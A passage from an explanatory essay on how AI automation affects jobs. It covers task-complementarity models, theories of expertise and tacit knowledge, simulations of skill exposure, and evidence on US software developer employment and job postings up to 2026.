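|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 1.27 | 2.06 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Output doubles when the machine does half the tasks, even though it does none of them better than the worker did before. The machine could be 13 percent worse at those five tasks and output would still not fall below its original level. Output starts to fall once the machine takes on more than six tasks. By then the worker has time to do each remaining task at quality 1.20, so giving one more to a machine of quality 1 lowers output by more than the worker's extra focus on the rest raises it.

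This is a turning point in output per worker, and a sensible firm would stop there, automating six tasks and keeping the worker for four. The effect of a better machine matters more to the worker. The next table shows the best number of tasks for the firm to automate at each level of machine quality, and compares the result with a machine that does all ten tasks alone.

| Machine quality | Tasks the machine does | Output with the worker | Output of machines alone | What the worker adds |
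|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 9 | 32.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.6 | 10 | No worker needed | 110.0 | 0 |

The worker's contribution more than triples, then disappears once the machine's quality passes 1.58, the highest quality the worker can reach by spending all ten hours on a single task. The size of these numbers means little, because the example ignores the cost of the machines and the fall in price that so much extra output would cause. But Hanson found the same pattern for whole economies, although the contribution disappears much more suddenly here. A reader commenting on Imas's essay raises the same objection about white-collar workers, saying they will become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

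Firms' incentives could make the end even more abrupt. Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, but it saves the whole salary if the task is the last one. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose jobs consist of a few tasks, than about management consultants, whose jobs combine seven or eight complementary ones. But as machines take over a consultant's tasks, that job also comes to consist of only a few, so the incentive to automate the rest grows just when the worker seems most valuable.

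Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation can come in bursts even if machines improve steadily, because automating one task changes the return to automating another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order of tasks in a workflow. Another reason, given in *Workflows and Automation*, is that people get better at some tasks by doing related ones. An analyst who stops cleaning data may lose the familiarity with it needed to interpret it well. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that machines could do, and automating the first few tasks in a linked group changes output very little, while automating the rest changes it more. Under these models, we would expect a long calm period even in a job that is about to change a great deal.

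A bottleneck that keeps workers needed may not last. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, shows that demand for human work rises when machines do some steps of a complex task and falls when they do all of them. He treats the human steps as a limit on economic growth, which full automation removes. Investors would pay a great deal to remove that limit. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as data accumulates, and under the model's conditions they eventually become cheaper than people at almost every task, even when the tasks are complements.

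Employers can also redesign a job around its bottleneck. Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital might give the remaining radiologists a broader role that includes checking the AI, or divide consultation and checking between two specialists. If ten lawyers each have one hour of essential work left in a day, a firm may prefer to give all ten hours to one or two of them. People would still handle the bottleneck, but most of the lawyers would lose their jobs unless cheaper legal work brought in many more clients.

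### Which tasks machines take

In the O-ring example, all ten tasks are equally hard. In most jobs, some tasks take years to learn and others take an afternoon, and Autor and Thompson argue that this difference determines who gains from automation. In their model, a worker can do every task up to her level of expertise and none above it. To hold a job, she must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do.

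Suppose an occupation's hardest task ranks 60 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, and machines gradually become able to do harder tasks. While machines are below 60, they take over the easier tasks, the people who can do the hard ones produce more, and pay rises. When machines reach 60, anyone can do the remaining work, so newcomers enter, employment jumps, and pay drops to the level of work that takes no special training. Pay then rises again from that lower level as the whole economy becomes more productive.

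To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018, and combined them with data on pay and employment for 1980 and 2018. To avoid relying on their own opinion of each job, they measured expertise by the rarity of the words in the task descriptions. "Luminance", for instance, is almost a thousand times less common than "color" in texts used in American schools and colleges. The measure gives some odd results. "Mop" is also rare in those texts, and executives look less expert than they are because their tasks have vague descriptions such as preparing plans. Autor and Thompson partly corrected for words like "mop" with a list of 3,000 words that most nine- and ten-year-olds know.

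They then used software that compares the meaning of sentences to find out which tasks had disappeared from each occupation, which had stayed and which were new. File clerks, for example, had stopped punching data onto cards and now entered it into computer systems.

Occupations that required one standard deviation more expertise paid about 16 percent more in 1980 and 31 percent more in 2018. Among occupations in the same broad group whose workers had similar education, the gaps were about 7 and 12 percent. Autor and Thompson also report that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent relative to other occupations, while its relative employment fell. Where required expertise declined, pay fell and employment grew.

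Something other than automation could have caused those patterns, so Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks, the kind computers were best at taking over. Occupations predicted to become more expert did, and their pay rose while their share of employment fell. The reverse happened to those predicted to lose expertise. The bookkeeping clerks, whose pay rose as their numbers fell, fit this wider pattern.

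It is less clear that bookkeeping clerks were in greater demand. If hours per clerk stayed the same, employers spent about 5 percent less in total on bookkeeping clerks in 2018 than in 1980, and more than twice as much on inventory clerks, whose hourly pay had fallen. Autor and Thompson's argument is therefore a reason to expect that skilled people who remain in an occupation will keep their pay, but it is much less informative about how many will remain. Thompson notes in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that firms can often shrink such occupations gradually by not replacing people who leave. This is easier on existing staff but leaves fewer openings for people hoping to enter the occupation.

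The years from 1977 to 2018 may also be a poor guide to the effects of AI. For most of that time, programmers had to spell out the rules a computer followed. In professional jobs, the tasks that could be reduced to rules were mostly supporting ones, such as filing and data entry, so people tended to keep the expert work. AI systems learn from examples and can pick up skills that nobody knows how to put into rules. Autor and Thompson recognise this difference and apply their theory to medicine. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, it takes over one of a doctor's most expert tasks. Doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners could take on work that used to be closed to them and earn more, if regulators allow it.

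Even where experts and machines work well together, the partnership may be short. In chess and Go, teams of humans and computers briefly outperformed both humans and computers playing alone, until the computers improved and no longer benefited from human help. Autor and Thompson suspect the same may be happening in customer service.

Automation can also remove the hard part of a job before the easy part. Autor and Thompson give the example of Amazon's warehouses, where inventory software removed most of the thinking from the work and made the jobs plentiful and easy to enter. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs may become more technical, better paid and scarcer. Warehouse work would then have lost expertise first and gained pay later, the opposite of the order many people expect for skilled office workers.

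### New tasks and services people want from people

All these arguments concern existing work. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that didn't exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. US statistical agencies didn't recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. New work often requires know-how that few people have yet. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, who found that people doing new work earn a premium for this expertise. They also suggest that plants built during the Second World War helped move local workers into such jobs, so public policy can create new work, as inventors do.

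But the 60 percent figure covers almost eighty years, about two working lifetimes. It shows that people kept finding work across the economy as a whole, but not what happened to those whose skills became obsolete. Autor and Thompson note that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and they doubt that radiologists will become AI researchers if AI surpasses them at diagnosis. They also accept that new expertise may not emerge fast enough to make up for the losses. Korinek and Suh's account of new jobs implies that machines may be able to do much of the new work from the start.

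Customers may also want a person for some services even when a machine could provide them, as with the jobs reserved for humans in Hanson's model. Live music, tutoring and care are plausible examples. Workers in these services can gain from AI without using it, because customers who save money elsewhere have more to spend on such services. But their pay also depends on how many other people enter the work. If spending on these services doubles while the number of workers triples, average pay falls by a third.

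People who want a human to serve them don't always want the expertise that the job used to require. For example, a patient may insist that a human explain a diagnosis made by software. Explaining it well takes skill and patience, but probably less medical training than making it. If so, Autor and Thompson's theory implies that more people could do the job of explaining diagnoses, and that it would pay less than a doctor earns today.

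## The case that less skilled and junior workers are replaced first

In the insurance office, the same software made Anna more valuable and left Ben without work. Some economists expect AI to do this on a large scale, helping experts while replacing people whose main work is a chore to those experts. AI could then raise demand for senior lawyers while reducing demand for paralegals. Less skilled and less experienced workers would lose work first, although skilled workers might follow later.

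### A simulation with core and side skills

*The rise of generative AI* (Auer, Köpfer and Švéda, 2024), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, simulates how this could happen in 711 US occupations. In the paper's example, an AI that can keep books gives doctors more time to examine patients, because bookkeeping is a side skill that supports their main work. The same AI threatens bookkeepers' jobs because bookkeeping is their core skill, meaning one that defines the occupation.

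The simulation has four steps:

1. The O\*NET database rates about 33 cognitive skills in each occupation, such as mathematics and speaking, by importance and difficulty. Lawyers and paralegals both need to speak well, but lawyers need a higher level.
2. Auer and colleagues treat AI ability as a dial on the same difficulty scale, which runs from 0 to 6. AI can perform every skill at or below the dial's setting.
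3. The most important third of an occupation's skills count as core skills, and the rest as side skills.
4. The simulation covers only computer work, so the share of skills within AI's reach counts only for the share of working time spent at a computer. GPT-4 estimated that time from descriptions of each occupation's tasks.

exposure = share of time at a computer × share of skills within AI's reach

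Suppose, with invented figures, that a bookkeeper spends 80 percent of her time at a computer and a doctor 30 percent. At a given level of AI capability, AI can perform all of the bookkeeper's core skills, so her core exposure is 80 percent. It can perform half of the doctor's side skills and none of the core ones, so the doctor has a side exposure of 15 percent and a core exposure of zero. Auer and colleagues treat core exposure as a measure of replacement, and they measure help by how much side exposure exceeds core exposure.

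A setting of 2 corresponds to the speaking skills of an industrial truck driver, 3 to the problem-solving of a medical appliance technician, and 4 to a psychiatrist's powers of persuasion. The results differ by pay:

| AI ability | Average exposure, all skills | Lowest-paid quarter of workers | Highest-paid quarter of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.0) | 7% | Almost no core skills, some side skills | Almost no core skills, some side skills |
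| Moderate (3.0) | 17% | Core about as exposed as side | Core 5%, side 27% |
| High (4.0) | 36% | Core about 25%, side about 25% | Core 20%, side 62% |

In the simulation, AI with low ability helps everyone a little, because side skills are usually easier than core ones. At moderate ability, it still mostly helps the highest-paid workers but begins to threaten the lowest-paid. Help for the lowest-paid quarter peaks at 15 percent, at an ability setting of about 2.5. Help for the highest-paid quarter peaks at about 50 percent, at a setting of 3.7, then drops sharply. At a setting of 5, about 60 percent of the highest-paid workers' core skills are exposed. So here too, AI helps skilled workers before it replaces them, but other people lose work before they do.

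The workers most at risk are office and administrative staff, rather than low-paid workers in general. Their exposure is almost 40 percent at moderate AI ability, compared with 10 to 25 percent in most industries. At high ability, core exposure is only slightly higher for the lowest-paid group (25 percent) than for the highest-paid (20 percent). Most of the overall gap between the groups comes from the help that well-paid workers get with their side skills. Many low-paid workers also have little exposure because they rarely use a computer. Even at low ability, AI can perform over 40 percent of the cognitive skills that cleaning jobs require, but it can't do the physical cleaning.

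This is a thought experiment from 2024. The dial's settings don't correspond to dates, and using a single setting implies that AI is always equally good at mathematics and negotiation. The simulation also leaves out costs, wage changes and moves between occupations.

### Whether the core skills of well-paid work are still out of reach

Auer and colleagues conclude that white-collar workers stay safe for longer because their core skills are hard to automate. How much longer depends on how capable AI is now. They estimate this by finding the level of AI ability that reproduces the average exposure in earlier research. The 2023 exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues correspond to a level of 3.6, or about 3 if AI can also take over a quarter of social interaction. By the first estimate, the AI of 2023, with some extra software, was already close to the point where it helps the highest-paid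 workers most. Matching a single average is a crude method, but models have improved a great deal since 2023.

Direct tests of professional work are more informative. *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark of tasks from 44 of the highest-earning knowledge occupations in nine large sectors, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In blind tests on 220 of them, the best model's work was rated as good as or better than the expert's 47.6 percent of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Many of these tasks were the main work of well-paid occupations, so AI could do part of those occupations' core work a year after the BIS paper.

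By September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) was testing models on weeks-long projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63 percent of head-to-head comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model completes 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes each. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes each.

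It is therefore no longer safe to assume that AI can't learn the core skills of well-paid computer work. Experts still have work to do, because AI makes mistakes and anyone responsible for the result would want to check it. On a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit ignorance) was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

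AI may still acquire harder skills later than easier ones, as the simulation assumes. But if AI ability rises quickly from 3 to 5, the financial analyst's losses could follow the bookkeeper's too soon for either to retrain.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

A related argument is based on workers' experience instead of their pay. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words, such as a surgeon's sense that the tension in a piece of tissue is wrong. New graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. If AI can supply only codified knowledge, it competes with new graduates and helps their senior colleagues.

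In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis connects this to Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise. Looking up case law may be the most expert task a first-year lawyer does, but it distracts a partner from advising clients. If AI takes over the search, it removes expert work from the beginner's job and inexpert work from the partner's. The argument fits the payroll evidence that employment fell mainly among young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

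Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, turn the argument into a model. A worker's own codified knowledge and the AI's go into a single pool, and the pool complements tacit knowledge. In a simple version of their equation, where C is the pool and T is tacit knowledge:

output = 2 × C × T / (C + T)

The next table uses invented figures and supposes that AI adds 30 units to everyone's pool.

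| Worker | Own codified knowledge | Tacit knowledge | Output without AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate beginner | 10 | 5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Experienced graduate | 10 | 20 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Experienced non-graduate | 5 | 20 | 8.0 | 25.5 |

Experienced graduates' lead over experienced non-graduates shrinks from 67 to 5 percent. But they now produce three times as much as beginner graduates, up from twice as much.

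Even the beginner produces more with AI, so a smaller gain than the experienced graduate's doesn't by itself explain why firms would hire fewer beginners. One possible reason is that prices fall. If the extra output halves the price of the work, the experienced graduate's output is worth as much as before, but the beginner's is worth a third less. Firms that can't cut starting pay by a third would then hire fewer beginners.

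Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the model on US wages from 2018 to mid-2026. After the release of ChatGPT, the extra pay for each year of schooling fell by about 7 percent in highly exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. The extra pay for another year of experience rose early in careers but fell after about eighteen years. The researchers attribute the later fall to know-how tied to older tools and routines, which loses value when the tools change.

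Employers seem to care about the task as well as the worker's seniority. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and randomly assigned them to read about entry-level work involving either standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, or tasks needing judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner on a five-point scale. The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for tasks needing judgement. Beginners whose work requires judgement may therefore be safer than those who do standardised tasks.

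The same survey gives less support to the idea that demand for experienced staff will grow. Most managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. But 31 percent expected to hire fewer beginners, and 25 percent expected to hire fewer experienced workers, while only 10 percent expected to hire more of them. Firms may end up hiring differently from what their managers expected.

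In *AI's Dual Impact on Labor Markets*, Valdes-Bobes (2025) finds evidence against the theory that tacit knowledge protects experienced workers from automation. Using data on how people use Microsoft's AI assistant, he scored occupations by how far AI could automate them. Occupations requiring more experience and training scored slightly higher when education was held constant. He suggests that much modern experience consists of routines that AI can learn. The paper is an unfinished draft, and it counts each of 738 occupations once for every industry and area, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But his explanation is plausible for jobs in which experience mostly means knowing a company's procedures.

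Tacit knowledge can also become codified. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that senior staff who work through an AI tool leave a record of their corrections and decisions. A firm could use that record to teach the AI what only the senior staff knew, such as why a certain client needs careful handling, and the seniors would then be helping to build their own replacement. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also suggests that the harm could shift from juniors to highly skilled workers if AI starts to replace people in other areas.

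A shortage of future experts could benefit senior workers. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), beginners acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts and do routine work in return. When machines do that work, the best experts take on fewer beginners, and some beginners learn from worse mentors. The next generation of experts is then less capable, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. This could keep today's best experts scarce for longer, unless AI learns what they know first. Ide also shows that this loss of expertise need not occur if AI saves experts enough time to run more projects and train more people.

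### When AI makes hard jobs easier

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) predicts that AI will help less skilled workers most. In its model, AI can make everyone faster at a task (augmentation), do the task itself (automation), or lower the skill a person needs to do it well (simplification). Simplification lets people compete for jobs that used to be too hard for them.

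They estimated the cost of being underqualified from the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. A worker's productivity at a task, compared with that of someone who meets its requirements, is:

e^(−0.044 × shortfall²)

The shortfall is how far the worker falls below the requirement for one skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. Being three points short lowers productivity by about 33 percent, and being two points short by about 16 percent. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, someone who was three points short becomes about 25 percent more productive at the task, while someone who already met the requirement gains nothing.

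Althoff and Reichardt then asked AI models to rate how AI would change 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers about a quarter of their time, can complete 22 percent of tasks alone, and most often lowers skill requirements by one point. Average wages rise by 28 percent. The ratio between wages at the 90th percentile and the 10th falls by 24 percent, so high earners who made four times as much as low earners would now make about three times as much. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress.

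Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly instead. Most of the growth in average wages comes from augmentation and automation. Simplification lowers average wages a little, because people learn less when their tasks are easier.

For skilled workers, the order of events could be almost the reverse of that in the BIS simulation. Architecture and engineering are among the fields with the largest gains in employment share and the largest falls in relative pay, because more people become able to do the work. Competition from less qualified people could therefore lower an engineer's pay long before AI can do the engineer's job.

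Not all less skilled workers gain by keeping their present jobs. In the model, machines can do all twelve of a telemarketer's tasks, and total pay in office and administrative work falls. Displaced workers move to other occupations, which the BIS simulation leaves out. Moving is equivalent to a 29 percent wage loss in the model. The model has no unemployment, so everyone finds work, and a clerk who spends a year looking for a job would fare worse than these results imply.

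The wage gains also depend on AI being easy to adopt. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of learning and reorganising, which they estimate to be highest for workers who learn slowly, the wage ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. The prediction of lower inequality therefore depends much less on easy adoption than the prediction of a large rise in average wages does.

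Job advertisements provide some evidence of simplification. In occupations where the model predicted more simplification, the expertise required in ads fell relative to other occupations from 2022 to early 2026. But lower requirements don't prove that less skilled people got the jobs.

### Who does a task once AI is good at it

The models differ on who does a hard task once AI can do most of it. The BIS simulation counts a skill within AI's reach as exposed and treats workers whose core skill it is as at risk. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, a person keeps the task unless AI can complete at least 90 percent of it, and that person may now need less skill. An AI that drafts contracts well but makes occasional mistakes might therefore replace a paralegal in the BIS simulation but help the paralegal do a lawyer's work in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

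*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) compares AI that can work alone with AI that can only assist a person. AI that only assists helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it supplies knowledge they lack. AI that works alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people and raises total output more than AI that only assists. But if AI that works alone becomes as knowledgeable as the best humans, the most knowledgeable people lose too.

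Models that can carry out projects lasting several weeks are closer to working alone than the chatbots of 2023. As they become more reliable, they may fully automate tasks that AI has made easier for people. That would weaken the case that less skilled workers will move into better jobs. The law could slow this by requiring a qualified person to approve a diagnosis or a contract. Such a rule might also stop a nurse or a paralegal from using AI to take over the expert's work, so licensed experts could keep their advantage for longer than their skills alone would allow.

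## What software jobs show about demand

Programming is among the work that AI does best and most often, so software jobs are a good test of these rival predictions. In the Federal Reserve paper *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 percent of American workers but accounted for more than a third of queries to the AI model Claude in early 2025. They also compare two measures of AI exposure, the scores by Eloundou and colleagues and a measure based on how people use Claude. The two measures agree on only about half of the jobs in the most exposed fifth, but both put over 98 percent of coders there.

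As in cotton and steel, the number of workers depends on whether output grows faster than output per worker:

percentage change in developers ≈ percentage change in software output − percentage change in output per developer

### Output and output per developer

Bessen reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By his calculation, software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3 percent a year.

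Bessen gives no dates for the 9.3 percent annual growth in output, but the figure fits the whole period from 2003 to 2025 better than the period since ChatGPT. Output per developer rose by 150 percent over those 22 years, or 4.3 percent a year, which leaves a little under 5 percent a year for growth in the number of developers. Subtracting the 6.0 percent annual growth in output per developer since ChatGPT would leave only about 3 percent. At that rate, the number of developers would have grown by about 220,000 since late 2022, roughly half the increase he reports. His other figures imply that output grew by roughly 12 percent a year over that period.

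These figures suggest that by 2025 AI had raised the average developer's output only modestly. Three years of growth at 6.0 percent instead of 3.9 percent leave output per developer about 6 percent above its earlier trend. The case studies that Bessen cites found gains of 30 percent, 50 percent or more. The developers in those studies may already have been using the tools heavily, or faster coding may not have sped up the rest of a software project. Either way, the record employment shows how demand responded to a small gain in productivity, and demand might respond differently to a large one.

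Bessen expects a large gain to create jobs too. The number of developers grew while output per developer rose by 150 percent, so he finds it hard to see why another 50 percent rise would have a different effect. But the earlier rise took 22 years. Crane and Soto point out that cheaper coding is more likely to create jobs in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Bessen's elasticity formula leaves out this delay. If output per developer rose another 50 percent within two years, employers might need fewer developers for a while, even if the same gain spread over a decade would have created jobs.

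### How many developers there are

Sources differ widely on the number of software developers and how fast it is growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives 1.72 million developer jobs for 2025, while Bessen gives 2.5 million. The Bureau's figure for 2024, which appears in O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, was 1.69 million, so jobs grew by only 1.4 percent in a year. Bessen's figures imply growth of more than 5 percent a year since ChatGPT's release.

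Some of the difference probably comes from survey methods. Crane and Soto explain that household surveys classify people by their own descriptions of their work, while the Bureau's main occupational survey asks employers and combines three years of answers. Combining years makes the estimated levels more reliable but blurs recent changes.

Other counts cover different groups. *Employed full time*, a FRED data series on the St. Louis Fed's website, covers computer programmers, who are classed separately from developers and mostly turn developers' designs into code. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) covers everyone who works in computer systems design, whatever their job. That industry employs the most developers. Crane and Soto use a broad group of coding occupations.

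| Group | Number | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers, Bessen's count | 2.5 million (February 2026) | Up over 400,000 since November 2022 |
| Software developers, Bureau's count | 1.72 million (2025) | Up 1.4% in a year |
| Coders in ten occupations | About 5.8 million (November 2022) | Up about 1% a year since then |
| Full-time computer programmers | 352,000 (2025) | Down 17% since 2022 |
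| All staff in computer systems design | 2.36 million (September 2026) | Down 5% since March 2023 |

Bessen notes that the job title "programmer" has been in decline for decades, so the fall in the number of programmers may not be due to AI, even though writing code is their core skill and AI does it well. The number of full-time programmers also rose from 325,000 to 352,000 between 2024 and 2025. Job titles are unreliable, too. When Crane and Soto read how people described their jobs in a census survey, many of those classified as software developers said that they wrote code, so some programmers may have changed title and kept much the same work.

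Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that the United States had more software developers per capita in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. Neither figure suggests a collapse, but they don't show whether growth has been strong or almost absent.

### Comparing coders with their colleagues

Crane and Soto ask whether the growth of coding jobs changed after ChatGPT. They define coders using the O\*NET database, which rates the importance of programming in occupations from 1 to 5. Ten occupational groups score above their cut-off of 2.76. The largest are software developers and a combined group of computer scientists and web developers. The others include database administrators, statisticians and some physical scientists. O\*NET has no programming rating for software developers, so Crane and Soto gave them a 4 after reading the job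 descriptions. Leaving developers out doesn't change the results much.

The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT was released and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. The industries that employ coders could have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, so Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if coding jobs had kept pace with other jobs in those industries.

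Suppose software contractors employ 450 coders and retailers employ 50. The number of other staff then falls by 10 percent at the contractors and rises by 4 percent at the retailers. If the number of coders had changed at the same rates, there would now be 405 at the contractors and 52 at the retailers, or 457 in total. If there are only 440, coding jobs have fallen by 60 from the original 500. The industries' growth and decline account for 43 of these lost jobs, and something specific to coders accounts for the other 17.

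Relative to this counterfactual, coder employment growth has been about 3 percentage points a year lower since ChatGPT's release than before it. With 5.8 million coders, that comes to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs over three years. Crane and Soto repeated the comparison for the occupations least exposed to AI and, in most versions, found no clear change. This suggests that the slowdown among coders wasn't just part of a wider slowdown in employment.

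The estimate has some weaknesses. When Crane and Soto make the group of coding occupations about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results still point to a slowdown, but about half are no longer statistically significant. They also tested for sudden changes and found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. They think the test probably merged the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI, since the gap doesn't widen noticeably until mid-2024. They may be right, but then the test offers little support for an effect of AI.

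### A record and a shortfall

The number of employed coders can reach a record and still fall short of its earlier trend. If it grows by 1 percent a year from 5.8 million, it will rise by about 180,000 in three years. At the earlier rate of 4.9 percent, it would rise by nearly 900,000.

The record level is reassuring for people already in the occupation because it shows that AI had not reduced the total number of developers by early 2026. The shortfall matters more to people hoping to enter, because growth creates openings even when nobody leaves. If universities and coding courses planned for growth of 5 percent and the occupation grew by 1 percent, many graduates would have to find other work even though no developer had lost a job.

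Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders would have found work in other occupations, and some of those jobs may now include coding. AI may also have raised demand for labour elsewhere in the economy, an effect their method can't detect.

Their method can also show a shortfall when a new technology creates jobs for coders. If AI makes software so cheap to produce that a software company hires 50 percent more coders but doubles its other staff, such as sales and support, the method counts the coders as falling behind because the other staff grew faster. Crane and Soto found something similar with bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat after about 1980, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Relative to the growth of banking, tellers still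 suffered a large negative shock.

The shortfall therefore comes closer to measuring displacement alone, while the total number of coders reflects both displacement and the growth that cheaper software brings. We would expect to see both a shortfall and rising employment if AI were doing part of developers' work while demand for software grew.

But the software industry has shown little sign of such growth. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, total employment grew by 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and has shrunk by about 1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release. Employment at software publishers went from growing by almost 9 percent a year to not growing. Most of the recent growth in coding jobs has been in industries where coders are a smaller part of the workforce, such as banking. The number of coders in those industries has risen by almost 2 percent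 a year since ChatGPT's release, while it has stayed flat in the coder-heavy industries.

This helps explain how the number of developers could reach a record while employment in computer systems design fell. AI may make it easier for a bank to write its own software instead of paying a contractor, though none of these figures tests that idea.

### The rebound in job postings

Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed have fallen much further than employment. Pallás shows that they peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level. By the time ChatGPT was released nine months later, they had dropped by 39 percent, which was 53 percent of the total fall. AI can't have caused that part of the decline, except perhaps through earlier coding tools that few firms were using.

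Developer postings have since begun to recover. In July 2026, Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, reported that they had risen by almost 15 percent since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, while postings for all jobs had fallen by 7 percent. Developer postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while overall postings were near theirs. By 9 October 2026, according to Pallás, developer postings were 28 percent higher than in May 2025, and overall postings had hardly changed.

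The relation between AI exposure and job postings has also reversed. Postings fell more in occupations with greater AI exposure between May 2022 and May 2026, but from May 2025 to May 2026 postings in those occupations generally rebounded more. We would expect this if AI had begun to raise demand for the workers it can help. But occupations where postings had fallen furthest also had the most room to recover, and Indeed Hiring Lab doesn't adjust its comparison for this or other influences.

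The rebound began around the time coding agents became widely available, but the timing alone doesn't show that the agents caused it. In April 2026 developer postings were 14 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 47 percent of them mentioned AI. Employers might mention AI because it makes developers more valuable, or just because they now expect every developer to use it.

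Openings at technology companies have followed a different trend from those at employers as a whole. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data on openings at over 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and 2.5 percent in the year to autumn 2026, and there were fewer that autumn than in March. Indeed's figures cover American employers of every kind, so both trends could be accurate if new developer jobs are increasingly outside the technology industry, as Crane and Soto's employment figures suggest.

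Openings also don't always lead to hires. Rachitsky reports that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the peak in 2022. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44 percent while hires have dropped by 17 percent. He attributes this to good engineers getting harder to find. But firms that can't find enough good people would normally raise pay, and the pay in developer advertisements rose by only 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Firms may instead have become pickier, or may be advertising jobs they don't urgently need to fill.

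Hiring can fall without reducing the number of developers if fewer people leave. Indeed Hiring Lab found that quit rates fell in nearly every industry between May 2022 and May 2026. Low turnover is comfortable for developers who have jobs, but it makes the occupation harder to enter than total employment suggests.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and AI investment

Several other things changed in 2022, including interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising them two weeks after software postings peaked, and its main rate went from almost zero to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half. Software is sensitive to interest rates because firms pay developers now for products that bring in money later. A project that costs $1 million today and brings in $1.2 million five years from now is profitable if borrowing is free. At 5 percent interest, that future income is worth about $940,000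 today, so the project loses money.

Crane and Soto's comparison removes the effect of interest rates only if firms cut all kinds of staff by the same proportion. A software company that cancels a new product may lay off the developers working on it and keep the people who run payroll. The effect of high interest rates would then show up in the comparison as a shock specific to coders.

Firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) found that software had the biggest boom and bust in vacancies of any sector. Crane and Soto calculate that by mid-2025, employment in coder-heavy industries was about where we would expect, given their growth before the pandemic and the usual slowdown in fast-growing industries.

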